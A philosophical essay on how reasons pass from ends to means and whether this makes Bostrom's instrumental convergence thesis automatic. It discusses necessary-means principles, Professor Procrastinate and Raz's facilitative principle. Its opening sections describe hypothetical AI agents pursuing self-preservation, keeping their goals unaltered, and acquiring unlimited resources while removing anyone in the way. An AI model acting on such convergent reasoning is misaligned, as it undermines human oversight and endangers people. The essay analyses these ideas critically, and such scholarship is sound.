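# How reasons pass from ends to means, and whether this makes instrumental convergence automatic

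## What reasons, ends and means are, and where instrumental convergence uses them

An instrumental reason is a reason to do one thing because it serves another. A walker who wants to stay dry in the rain has a reason to put up an umbrella, even if she doesn't value umbrellas for their own sake. Almost nobody denies this, but philosophers who try to state the general rule behind it disagree about which helpful actions there is a reason to take, how strong such a reason is, and whether wanting something is enough to produce one. Their disagreement bears on the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated with artificial agents in mind in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue many of the same things as means to those aims, such as resources and their own survival.

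### Reasons, ends and means

A reason here means a consideration that counts in favour of an action. The phrase is T. M. Scanlon's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses it to introduce the subject. Most philosophers take such considerations to be facts. For example, the fact that it is raining counts in favour of putting up an umbrella.

Other reasons can outweigh a given reason. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. The speaker ought to do whatever the balance of all the reasons requires. So the claim that the walker has a reason to put up the umbrella is modest. It leaves open how much the reason weighs, and it could be true even if the walker ought to keep the umbrella closed because of lightning.

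Reasons also differ in where they come from. In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, Kiesewetter and Gertken's model of an instrumental reason is the reason to visit the dentist as a means to avoiding toothache. On this model, a reason is instrumental when it is explained by the action being a means to something else there is reason to do. A final reason has no such explanation. The reason to avoid pain is a good candidate, since most people would see no need to say what avoiding pain is for. Instrumental reasons can form long chains (there is a reason to telephone the dentist, and so a reason to find the number), but on the usual view each chain depends on a final reason.

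An end, or goal, is what an agent aims at, whether or not there is anything to be said for aiming at it. A means is an action that helps to bring the end about. In ordinary English the umbrella is the means, but in this literature the means is putting it up. Not all means work in the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) has a tidy set of cases:

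- Flicking a switch causes the room to light up.
- Playing one measure of a sonata does not cause the playing of the sonata. It is part of it.
- Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending.
- Vaccination removes an obstacle, by preventing an illness that might have stopped a pupil from finishing the school year.

Many means, of all these kinds, offer only a chance of success.

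A necessary means is an action the agent must take to achieve the end, and a sufficient means is one that guarantees the end. Using the umbrella is neither, since the walker could stand in a doorway instead, and a gust might turn the umbrella inside out. Most everyday means help achieve an end without being necessary or sufficient for it.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* uses the umbrella example to show what an instrumental reason seems to depend on. A walker has no instrumental reason to put up an umbrella full of holes, since it would keep nobody dry, or to put one up under a canopy, where the walker is already dry. The reason also seems to vanish if the walker would rather get wet, because the goal is missing. Philosophers who argue about instrumental reasons mostly agree about the umbrella with holes, but they often disagree about the missing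 goal.

### Three questions about what an agent does

We can easily confuse what there is reason for an agent to do, what the agent could coherently intend, and what it will do.

Take someone who wants a gin and tonic and pours from a bottle that she believes holds gin. It holds petrol. Her intention to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it fits perfectly with her desire and her belief, so she is coherent. Yet on any view that ties reasons to her actual circumstances, she has no reason to drink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality uses this case to separate coherence from reasons, and White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, has another in which the agent makes no factual mistake. Carla is set on destroying Ralph's reputation. If she keeps passing up chances to do it, something is wrong with her as a reasoner. But it does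 not follow that there is any reason for her to spread malicious rumours, because she could put her mind in order just as well by dropping the project. (Whether there is always a reason to be coherent is itself a matter of dispute.)

An agent who has a reason to act may not act on it. In the encyclopedia's entry on reasons for action, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, but she does so because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. Agents also overlook reasons (the walker may not have noticed the rain), misjudge their weight, or have better reasons to do something else. Predicting conduct from a reason therefore requires assuming that the agent will notice it, will respond to it, and has no weightier reason against it.

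### Bostrom's two theses

The orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's paper is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. An artificial mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating decimal places of pi, or maximising the number of paperclips. Bostrom allows for some exceptions in extreme cases. A very unintelligent system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will find easy to build.

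Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he deliberately sets aside any "normatively thicker" idea of rationality. His example, borrowed from Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. That indifference may be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and so count as highly intelligent in this sense.

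Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that we can predict some of what an intelligent agent would do, even if it might want anything. He claims that there are several "instrumental values", things worth having as means, and that agents with any of "a wide range" of final goals, in many different situations, would be more likely to succeed if they had them. These values are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". For example, an umbrella is useful only to people who want to stay dry, but money is useful to nearly everyone, since even someone who wants to get wet could spend it on a ticket to the swimming pool.

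Bostrom discusses five such values. One is self-preservation, since an agent that still exists later can keep working toward its goal. Another is goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unaltered, since a future self is more likely to work toward those goals if it still has them. Cognitive enhancement improves the agent's decisions. Technological perfection gives it more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever it values. Resource acquisition helps because matter, energy and time are useful in almost any project.

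He qualifies several of these, which explains the cautious phrase "a wide range". A software agent that can copy itself may put little value on preserving any particular copy. An agent whose trading partners can inspect its goals might change them to make its promises credible. More intelligence is not always worth the resources it takes. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

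This pattern of argument is older than the worry about AI. Sharadin finds it in Kant, who on one common reading argued that limited creatures will sometimes need help whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls's "primary goods" are another example, since a rational person would want them whatever that person's idea of a good life. Sharadin calls the reasons in such arguments convergent instrumental reasons: instrumental reasons that agents have almost whatever their final goals are. Kant and Rawls drew comforting conclusions from them, but Bostrom concluded that an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible could have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone in the way.

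### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis contains two claims. The first is about what would raise the chances of achieving a goal, and the second is about what agents are likely to do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and observes that many later writers include only Goal Realization in their definition of convergence. For instance, Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, defines convergence as the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, which on its face is not a prediction about what agents will do.

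The forecast does not follow automatically. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if there were no risk of being caught, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if staying in existence serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve all of them taken together. For example, an umbrella would help a cyclist stay dry, but a cyclist who also wants to stay upright will leave it at home.

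In his abstract, Bostrom connects the two halves of the argument by saying that agents will pursue similar intermediate goals "because they have instrumental reasons to do so". In full, the argument is that resources would help an agent achieve its goal, so the agent has a reason to acquire them; an intelligent enough agent will recognise that reason; and it will act on the reason unless something outweighs it. Bostrom defends the claim about recognition, arguing that more intelligent agents are more likely to see the true instrumental reasons for their actions. Thorstad's bank example is relevant to whether something outweighs the reason. But Bostrom says almost nothing about the first step, from "this would help" to "there is a reason to do it". He writes only, about self-preservation, that the prospect of being useful to one's goal later "creates an instrumental reason" to be around.

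One could try to do without reasons. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest value after weighting each outcome by its probability. He then asks what such an agent would probably choose if we knew nothing about its final goals. This is a respectable way to make forecasts, although Tarsney finds that they may be of limited use, since we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about its goals. The approach also makes the link between goals and choices part of the description of the agent. Bostrom words his argument in terms of reasons, and Sharadin is right that it then needs a principle connecting reasons with what helps achieve a goal.

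Either a transmission principle or promotionalism might explain why an agent has a reason to take a means to an end. A transmission principle is a rule for when a reason for an end yields a reason for a means to it. Promotionalism is the view that an agent has an instrumental reason for an action if and only if, and because, the action promotes one of the agent's goals. ("Promotes" means something like "serves" or "advances", and philosophers disagree about how to define it exactly.) A transmission principle therefore applies only if there is already a reason for the end, while promotionalism requires only that the agent have a goal that the action promotes.

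This makes no difference for the walker, who wants to stay dry when there is presumably some reason to stay dry. Two of White's examples show where the views differ. Suppose a man decides to turn the square tiles in his bathroom through ninety degrees, which will leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. Tearing up the tiles serves his goal, so promotionalism implies that he has a reason to do it. If there is no reason to turn the tiles, a transmission principle gives him no reason to tear them up. In the other example, a parent ought to see that a child is educated but has no intention of doing so. There is a reason to educate the child, so a transmission principle implies that there is a reason to enrol the child in school. Promotionalism implies this only if schooling serves some goal the parent has.

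A transmission principle does not by itself determine which ends are worth pursuing. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, defines a person's ends as whatever that person has underived reason to do or bring about, and leaves open whether desires supply those reasons. Someone who accepts transmission and thinks that wanting a thing always gives one a reason to get it can find a reason for the man to tear up his tiles. Someone who instead thinks reasons come from what is really valuable can find one only if turned tiles have some value.

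How much a defender of convergence must prove depends on which view of reasons they start from. Orthogonality allows for agents that want only to count sand. On the promotionalist's view, such an agent has a reason to acquire resources if resources promote the counting. A defender who relies on transmission must also show that there is some reason to count sand, and do the same for nearly every other goal an agent might have.

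Reports of what most philosophers think about instrumental reasons are hard to reconcile. Sharadin writes that almost everyone is a promotionalist about them. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, reports that most theorists find it obvious that having an end does not guarantee a reason to take even the necessary means to it, and then argues that they may be wrong. Promotionalism comes very close to entailing that having an end does guarantee such a reason. Opinion may have shifted between the two papers, but it seems likelier that some people use "instrumental reason" in a thin sense, for whatever serves an agent's goal, without meaning that there is anything to be said for doing it. Bostrom's usage can be read that way, given how he defines intelligence. The step from "this helps" to "there is a reason" would then be safe, but only because "reason" would add nothing to "helps",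 and the prediction of instrumental convergence would rest entirely on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

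## Passing a reason to the necessary means

Thomas Nagel wrote in 1970 that if thirst is a reason to drink, it is also a reason for whatever enables one to drink. He took this to be a general property of reasons for action, which "transmit their influence over the relation between ends and means". Later philosophers have tried to state this as an exact rule, and Brunero (2024) collects several of their attempts in *The Primacy of the Practical*.

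On this account, the thirsty person's thirst is already a reason to drink before she decides to, and the same thirst is a reason to walk to the tap. Her decision adds no new reason. White calls transmission a promising alternative to the view that pursuing an end gives someone reasons to take the means, since on that view people could create reasons "simply through an act of will".

In 2009 Michael Bratman gave a precise version of this principle for necessary means. If a consideration is a reason for an end, the agent can attain that end, and an action is a necessary means to it or a necessary part of it, then the consideration is also a reason for the action. The requirement that the agent can attain the end keeps hopeless projects from generating reasons. For example, if someone could never reach a summit, the view from it gives them no reason to buy crampons.

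Bratman was developing a principle of Kieran Setiya's, and Brunero borrows Setiya's definition of a necessary means. An action is a necessary means to an end if the agent could do something that is a means to the end, and everything she could do that is a means to it involves that action. This definition avoids Ross's paradox. If you post a letter, it follows that you post it or burn it, but it would be bizarre to conclude from "you ought to post the letter" that you ought to post it or burn it. A principle about necessary means doesn't justify that conclusion, because posting-or-burning is not a means to posting.

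### Three principles

Bratman's principle leaves open how weighty the inherited reason is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality sets out three simple principles that differ on this:

- Ought Necessity: if someone ought to achieve an end, she ought to take any necessary means to it.
- Strong Reasons Necessity: if someone has a reason to achieve an end, she has an equally strong reason to take any necessary means to it.
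- Weak Reasons Necessity: if someone has a reason to achieve an end, she has some reason to take any necessary means to it.

Bratman's principle is close to Weak Reasons Necessity. Mark Schroeder defended a version of Strong Reasons Necessity, also in 2009. Anyone who accepts the strong principle must accept the weak one. But someone could accept Ought Necessity and reject both reasons principles, and one grisly example gives people a motive to do so.

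### The don

A college can change its policies only by unanimous vote, and one old don votes against every change. There is a reason to improve the policies, and the only way to improve them is to kill him. Weak Reasons Necessity implies that there is some reason to kill the don. Strong Reasons Necessity implies that this reason is as strong as the reason to improve the policies. But many people would say there is no reason at all to kill him.

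The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this case is not a counterexample to Ought Necessity. The principle implies that someone ought to kill the don only when combined with the claim that someone ought to improve the policies. But nobody ought to improve them, because the need for a murder is a very strong reason to leave them alone. Unlike an ought, a reason can survive when other reasons outweigh it, so the two principles about reasons still produce the unwelcome result.

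Defenders of those principles can reply that the result sounds terrible but is true. Joseph Raz and Schroeder both argue along these lines. When we tell people that they have some reason to do a thing, we usually suggest that it is worth considering, and nobody would bother to mention a reason that the value of a man's life so vastly outweighs. This seems a decent reply, since even the strong principle makes the reason to kill the don no weightier than the reason for better college policy, which is feeble by comparison. A defender could also deny that there is any reason to improve the policies when doing so requires a murder, but that is harder to believe, since the old policies would still be just as bad for the students.

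### Professor Procrastinate

The other test case is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described in 1986. Someone has asked the professor to review a book. He ought to review it, and he can't do so unless he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never get round to writing the review, even though nothing will stop him from writing it.

Holly Smith published the original version in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) retells it and specifies the outcomes. A graduate student asks a professor for comments on a paper she will soon give as a job talk. If he agrees and writes the comments, she gets a first-rate job. If he declines, she asks somebody else, gets mediocre comments, and gets a second-rate job. If he agrees but doesn't write them, she gets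 no job.

Ought Necessity implies that Procrastinate ought to accept, since he ought to write the review and can't write it without accepting. That seems wrong to many people, because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. Strong Reasons Necessity has a similar problem. Professor Dispatch, also from Jackson and Pargetter's example, is in the same position as Procrastinate, except that he very probably will write the review if he accepts. Dispatch seems to have more reason to accept than Procrastinate has. But if both have equally good reason to review the book, Strong Reasons Necessity implies that they have equally good reason to accept.

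Weak Reasons Necessity does better, because Procrastinate plausibly has some reason to accept, given the small chance that he will surprise everyone. So both cases count against Strong Reasons Necessity, but each leaves a different principle intact.

Whether Procrastinate's case is a counterexample to Ought Necessity depends on a larger dispute between actualists and possibilists. Actualists hold that what people ought to do can depend on what they will do later, or are likely to do, while possibilists hold that it depends only on what they can do. An actualist therefore thinks that Procrastinate ought to decline, and a possibilist thinks that he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best thing he can do. The two sides can agree about his abilities and still disagree about whether his decision should treat his future laziness as a fixed fact, like tomorrow's weather.

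The main complaint against possibilism is that people who act on its verdicts can bring about the worst outcome available. The Procrastinate cases are mild, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a version in which the student would kill herself if she got no job, and possibilists still think the professor ought to agree. They usually answer by distinguishing unconditional obligations from conditional ones. The professor ought, unconditionally, to agree and write the comments, but given that he won't write them, he ought to decline.

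Another complaint is that a friend who knew Procrastinate well would tell him to say no. Possibilists can agree that the friend should say this but deny that Procrastinate ought to say no. Fred Feldman's example is a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. This is a good answer about advisers, but it is less convincing when the person deciding knows about her own weakness, as in a case of Christopher Woodard's. Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and fly, but she is afraid of flying, and if she bought the ticket she wouldn't board. It is hard to believe that this doesn't affect whether she should spend the money. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that boarding is under her control and that this is what matters.

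### Kiesewetter's defence of Ought Necessity

In 2015, Benjamin Kiesewetter published a defence of Ought Necessity that turns the Procrastinate case against the actualists. His *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles* restates the argument and repairs part of it in response to White's 2017 criticisms.

Kiesewetter first notes that most actualists do not think Procrastinate's laziness releases him from writing the review, since being reluctant to do something is a poor excuse for not doing it. So they hold that he ought to accept and write, and also that he ought to decline. Since he can't do both, actualists must give up a principle Kiesewetter calls joint satisfiability, which says that if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she can do both.

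This step relies on the claim that Procrastinate ought to decline. Someone could more cautiously deny only that he ought to accept, and say that he may do either. That would still make him a counterexample to Ought Necessity, but his obligations would no longer conflict. To rule this out, Kiesewetter needs a further argument from joint satisfiability to Ought Necessity.

Before that, he has to show that joint satisfiability is worth keeping. His argument concerns the "ought" with which people conclude their deliberations about what to do. It is irrational, he assumes, to believe that you ought in this sense to do something and yet not intend to do it. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

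1. Believing the truth about what you can do and what you ought to do never makes you irrational.
2. If you believe that you ought to do each of two things, and that you can't do both, those beliefs make you irrational. Either you fail to intend something you believe you ought to do, or you intend two things that you know to be incompatible.
3. Suppose that someone really ought to do each of two things and really can't do both. Then she could believe all this truly, and her true beliefs would make her irrational.
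4. That contradicts the first premise, so nobody is ever in that position.

Jackson and Pargetter had anticipated the worry about conflicting obligations. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they argue that Procrastinate can do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he does accept and write it, then it was false that he wouldn't, so the obligation to decline disappears and he has met all his obligations.

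The reply works only if there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. Suppose instead that it is only overwhelmingly likely that he won't write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* argues that the reply then fails, because even if he does write the review, it will still have been overwhelmingly likely that he wouldn't, so he will still have had an obligation to decline and will have violated it. There is also a difficulty in the original case. Jackson and Pargetter show that Procrastinate can avoid wrongdoing, but as long as he is not in fact going to write, both obligations hold, and if he knows this he still has to form some intention or other.

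*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* recommends the simpler view that Procrastinate ought to decline and has no obligation to accept and write. It argues that people act on reasons one act at a time, so there are no reasons for whole sequences of acts. This removes the conflict. Kiesewetter acknowledges that a similar view, which Goldman held in 1976, is compatible with both joint satisfiability and Ought Necessity. But such a view lets people get out of their obligations by being disposed to neglect them. Goldman later gave it up for this reason and became a possibilist.

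White attacks the second premise of Kiesewetter's argument. He says that someone like Procrastinate knows what he should do and can't bring himself to do it, so he is irrational before he forms any belief about declining. The belief that he ought to decline is a response to his irrationality, not its source. Kiesewetter answers that it could be both. Procrastinate makes one mistake by not intending to write, and given his beliefs, he must then make another, by either ignoring one of his supposed obligations or intending incompatible things. Kiesewetter adds that many people in Procrastinate's position are not weak-willed, because it has never occurred to them that they ought to write the review. Actualists would tell them to decline too. Kiesewetter's argument seems stronger on this point.

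Kiesewetter still has to explain why Procrastinate seems to get something right when he declines. He proposes that Procrastinate has a conditional obligation to make sure that if he won't write the review, he doesn't accept it. Procrastinate can meet this obligation either by declining or by accepting and writing, so it doesn't follow that he ought to decline. White objects that the conditional obligation follows trivially from the obligation to write, so the harm of accepting and then doing nothing plays no part in explaining it. Kiesewetter disputes the logic behind this objection, but he also answers that even if the logic holds, the harm could explain why the conditional obligation is more important than the obligation to write. That fits the example well, because the student who gets no job has more to complain about than the student who gets a second-rate one.

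### Whether the means inherits the whole reason

To get from joint satisfiability to Ought Necessity, Kiesewetter asks why obligations never conflict. His original answer was that a reason to do something is always an equally strong reason against anything incompatible with it. Suppose Radiohead and Portishead are playing on the same evening. Your reason to see Radiohead counts equally against seeing Portishead, and vice versa, so the balance of reasons can't favour seeing both.

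The same principle implies that reasons pass to necessary means. If you can't review a book without accepting the commission, then not accepting is incompatible with reviewing it. Your reason to review the book is therefore an equally strong reason against not accepting, that is, a reason to accept. This is Strong Reasons Necessity. Ought Necessity follows too. Any reason against accepting is an equally strong reason against reviewing, so if the balance of reasons favours reviewing, it must also favour accepting.

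In one of White's two counterexamples to the principle about incompatible actions, a doctor can treat only one of two patients. The first patient needs her more urgently, but she is not going to treat that patient. Kiesewetter's principle implies that, other things being equal, she has a decisive reason not to treat the second patient either. White finds this incredible, since a doctor who left the second patient untreated could hardly justify it by pointing to a patient she was also ignoring. Kiesewetter replies that she couldn't be acting on that reason, because to act on an instrumental reason you must intend the end it serves, and she knows that she won't treat the first patient. This explains why the excuse would be bad, but it doesn't make it much easier to believe that she has a decisive reason not to treat the second patient.

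White's other counterexample involves no failing on anyone's part. Suppose there are four equally good ways of achieving an end, and one is enough. You could do any combination of the first three, but the fourth rules out the others. If each of the three excluded options supplies a reason against the fourth, there is more reason against the fourth than against any of the others, so you ought not to choose it, even though it is supposed to be just as good.

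Kiesewetter agrees that this conclusion is absurd. He first blames it on double counting. If Anthony needs Bea's help with his bookshelf, then somebody needs her help, but these two facts don't add up to a stronger reason for her to put off her shopping. Likewise, three reasons that all derive from the same end shouldn't add up. But he finds that the problem remains even with a single alternative. If two counters sell tickets to a Talking Heads reunion concert on the same terms, buying at one may rule out buying at the other, but this is no reason at all against buying at the first.

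He therefore restricts his principle to reasons that one can't ignore without some loss. These include final reasons and instrumental reasons for steps that belong to every best way of achieving an end, but not the reason to use a particular ticket counter. Kiesewetter suggests that what you ought to do depends only on reasons of the restricted kind. If that is right, the rest of the argument still supports Ought Necessity.

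The restriction solves the problem of the ticket counters, but it doesn't answer anyone who thinks that Procrastinate has less reason to accept than Dispatch. Niko Kolodny, for instance, has proposed a principle, which Brunero quotes, that makes the strength of a reason for a means depend partly on how likely the means is to help bring about the end. On that view Procrastinate has only a weak reason to accept, and the student's second-rate job could easily outweigh it. Kiesewetter has to answer that the low probability is Procrastinate's own doing and that he can't plead it in his favour. That is persuasive about what Procrastinate owes the student but less persuasive about what counts in favour of accepting, and the comparison with Dispatch is a serious problem for the claim of equal strength.

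Weak Reasons Necessity is the safest of the three principles. It can handle the case of the don, and it gives a believable verdict on Procrastinate as long as there is some chance that he will write. It would also be enough for the convergence argument, whose conclusion is only that agents have some reason to take certain steps.

### Why necessity is not enough

All three principles apply to very few cases. Brunero makes this point about Bratman's and Setiya's versions with the example of a chess player who stands to gain a lot by losing a match. Intending to lose would make her much more likely to lose, but it isn't necessary, because a good enough opponent might beat her anyway. A principle about necessary means therefore gives her no reason to intend to lose, although forming that intention is plainly sensible.

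The Talking Heads fan is in a similar position. Buying a ticket at one of the two counters may be a necessary means to seeing the concert. But she has to go to a particular counter to buy one, and neither counter is necessary, so the principles never give her a reason to go to either one. Even buying a ticket isn't necessary if a friend might give her a spare.

Most ends can be reached in several ways, and Bostrom does not claim that the intermediate goals he describes are indispensable. An agent that could count the sand on Boracay with the equipment it already has might count it faster or more reliably with additional equipment, but it doesn't need any. If reasons passed only to necessary means, the agent's goal of counting the sand would give it no reason to acquire more equipment.

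## Passing a reason to means that merely help

Someone with a good reason to be in Oxford could drive, take the train, take the bus, or ask a friend for a lift. None of these is necessary, but it would be odd to think that nothing counts in favour of taking the train. Raz (2005) uses this example in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* to introduce a rule for means that help but are not necessary.

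Under Raz's facilitative principle, someone who has an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to her that would help her do it. A plan is a sequence of steps, such as walking to the station, buying a ticket and boarding a train to Oxford. Whether she wants to go to Oxford makes no difference, because Raz denies that having a goal creates a reason.

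### Raz's restrictions

The word "undefeated" matters when good options compete. Suppose three films worth seeing, A, B and C, are showing and you have time for one. You should see A or B rather than C, and the case for A is no better than the case for B. Raz thinks you have a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy one for C. You still have a reason to see C, because it is a good film, but the reasons to see the others defeat it, and on his view a defeated reason doesn't pass to the means. If you buy a ticket for A, the case for seeing A improves, so your reason to buy a ticket for B disappears.

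The phrase "only one" keeps the reasons for alternative means from combining into a reason to take them all. You have a reason to take the train to Oxford and a reason to take the bus, but no reason to take both, because once you have arrived by train, the bus can't help you get there.

Raz adds two limits. First, a reason passes to a plan only if the plan has a reasonable chance of working. If you have a reason to visit your grandmother on Easter Island today but the airline staff are on strike, you still have that reason, but you have no reason to buy a plane ticket for today. Second, a reason for a plan is not automatically a reason for each of its steps. For example, you have a reason to fill the car with petrol only if you have settled on driving.

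One of Raz's arguments for the principle concerns Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old only when its crying disturbs her or she fears prosecution. She has a reason to feed the child properly, and Raz finds it senseless to deny that she also has a reason to buy food. Annabel also has a reason to read *Lord Jim*, although there would be nothing wrong with reading Hardy instead, and he thinks she therefore has a reason to take steps that would make reading it possible. The example of the child is persuasive, but buying food is nearly a necessary means, so Weak Reasons Necessity explains the example almost as well. The novel is a better test because she could borrow it, buy it or read it in a library.

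### Any one or each one

"Any one" is ambiguous. If your host says you may have any one of the cakes, then you may have the lemon cake. But if a teacher needs any one of the pupils to carry a chair, it doesn't follow that she needs Tom to carry it. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, interpreted Raz in the second way. On that reading, you have a reason to take the train, the bus or the car, but not necessarily a reason to take the train in particular. Broome thought the first reading would make the principle plainly false.

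Raz replied in the same symposium, in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, that Broome "should not have been charitable". Raz had meant that there is a reason for each of the plans. He based this on the more general principle that people have a reason to do anything that would bring them into line with the reasons they already have, which he regards as fundamental to practical reasoning.

This general thought supports a broader rule, which Kiesewetter and Gertken call Liberal Transmission. They take the name from Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011), which uses it for a closely related principle. Under this rule, if someone has a final reason to do something, she has a reason for any action that is a means to doing it. Deliberately not doing something can also be a means.

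Liberal Transmission gives you reasons that the facilitative principle does not. If your reason to see film C is a final one, it gives you a reason to buy a ticket, even if other reasons defeat it. You also have a reason to fill the car before you have decided to drive, because a single helpful step counts as a means. Kiesewetter and Gertken point out that Raz is inconsistent about defeated reasons. He says there is no reason to facilitate what a defeated reason supports, but one of his arguments against other philosophers works only if even defeated reasons pass to means.

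### Too many reasons

Suppose you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. Eating the tasty lunch already on the table would prevent hunger, but so would killing yourself. On the each-one reading, you therefore have a reason to kill yourself, and Broome objects that you plainly have none. Rippon adds that a reason to crack a joke at dinner is not a reason to crack a racist one, and that a reason to go to a party and have a drink is not a reason to drink petrol.

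Because someone might doubt that there is a final reason to tell jokes, Kiesewetter and Gertken use two reasons that most people would accept as final, a reason to keep a promise and one to avoid pain. In one case, you have promised a friend a surprise on his birthday, and you could keep the promise by cutting off your hand and giving it to him. In another case, you are the president of a powerful country and have a mild headache. A pill would cure it, but so would launching a nuclear missile, which would instantly kill you and hundreds of thousands of others. Liberal Transmission implies that you have a reason to launch the missile. Narrower rules like Raz's also have this problem, since nothing defeats your reason to get rid of the headache and the missile would certainly cure it.

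One response is to redescribe the final reason. Perhaps you never had a reason simply to avoid pain, only a reason to avoid it without needless harm to yourself and others. The missile would then not be a means to what you have reason to do. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that means can be bad in endless ways (wasteful, useless, cruel), so every final reason would need a long qualification to exclude them all. That looks artificial, and it conflicts with the ordinary thought that there is a reason simply to avoid pain.

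Raz prefers to accept that there is a reason for suicide in Broome's case. He argues that whether there is a reason for an action never depends on the reasons against it, and that a better way to get the same result is only a reason against the action. He also changes the example. Suppose your only reason to stay alive is to water a beautiful flower this evening, so that it gives passers-by pleasure for another two days at most. Raz asks whether it is still so clear that hunger gives you no reason at all to die. This helps his case a little, but people who still find this clear are not making an obvious mistake.

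Broome supports the intuition with an argument. However slight your reason to stay alive, you ought to stay alive, so avoiding hunger seems to add nothing to the case for suicide. A medical case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same structure. A doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which would relieve her pain. Drug 2 would neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would relieve the pain instead. Giving Drug 2 would help to cause the relief, but even the slightest drawback would make giving it a mistake, which suggests there was no reason to give it.

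Bedke doesn't count such superfluous actions as means, but suggests an answer for someone who does. If the end will come about whatever you do, it may give you as much reason to do nothing as to act. The patient's pain then counts equally for giving Drug 2 and for withholding it, and any small drawback to either option decides between them. The same answer works for Broome's lunch. Hunger counts equally for eating and for suicide, so the slightest reason to stay alive decides the matter. A reason may therefore have weight even if it loses to every rival consideration, provided that an equal reason supports the alternative.

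### Whether the oddity is only in the words

The more popular defence, familiar from the case of the don, is that such reasons exist but are too weak to mention. Raz suggests this about Broome's suicide case, drawing on Schroeder, who turns the idea into a test. Schroeder suggests that if God listed all the pros and cons of an action, the list might be infinitely long, and only the top of it would deserve our attention. We assume that any reason a speaker mentions comes from near the top. We assume this even more strongly if the speaker doesn't say what the reason is, since saying only that an action has something in its favour would tell us little.

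Schroeder's theory predicts that an absurd-sounding claim about what you have reason to do will sound less absurd when the speaker names the reason, and less so again when the speaker admits that it is a poor one. His example is the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds false. It sounds slightly less insane once he gives the reason, which is that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. He then adds that this is about as bad as reasons get, and that you would be irrational even to consider acting on it. He thinks the claim now sounds at least somewhat more reasonable.

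One of Kiesewetter and Gertken's two replies is that we often call something a reason even when other reasons massively outweigh it. If you could save either a thousand valuable paintings or one other valuable painting, it is natural to say that you have a reason to save the one. Schroeder could answer that saving a valuable painting is important in itself, while curing a mild headache isn't. But nobody finds it odd to call the headache a reason to take a pill, so it isn't too trivial to mention. He would have to say that calling something a reason sounds false only when the reason is both minor and massively outweighed. That might be true, but it is more complicated than the original explanation.

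Kiesewetter and Gertken's other reply applies Schroeder's test to the missile case. Even when everyone agrees beforehand that "a reason" may mean one far too weak to affect any decision, they still find it highly counterintuitive that a headache gives the president a reason to launch, and it is hard to disagree. This doesn't refute Schroeder, who predicted only that the idea would seem less absurd. But his theory doesn't explain why much of the absurdity remains.

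Kiesewetter and Gertken do better on the wording, then, but their case is weaker when they conclude from it that there is no such reason. If there were no pill and nothing else would work, launching the missile would be the only way to end the headache. Kiesewetter and Gertken accept that reasons pass to necessary means, so they would have to say that the president has a reason to launch it. This sounds about as mad as before. If they reply that it only sounds mad because the reason is negligible, a defender of Liberal Transmission can say the same when there is a pill in the drawer. Kiesewetter and Gertken call the problem a considerable disadvantage of Liberal Transmission, not a refutation, but even that seems a little strong when their own view faces a milder form of the same problem.

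### Means to means

Applying a transmission principle to its own results produces a different kind of absurdity. Kiesewetter and Gertken start with a reason to make a friend happy. Buying him a present would do that, so there is a reason to buy him one. You could buy it with money stolen from him, so there is a reason to steal from him. You could steal from him by killing him, so there is a reason to kill him.

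This case is worse than the missile case, because the missile would cure the headache, while killing your friend does nothing to make him happy. Rippon makes the same point with a less violent example, in which you need money to buy a lottery ticket and one way to get it is to sell the lottery ticket you already have.

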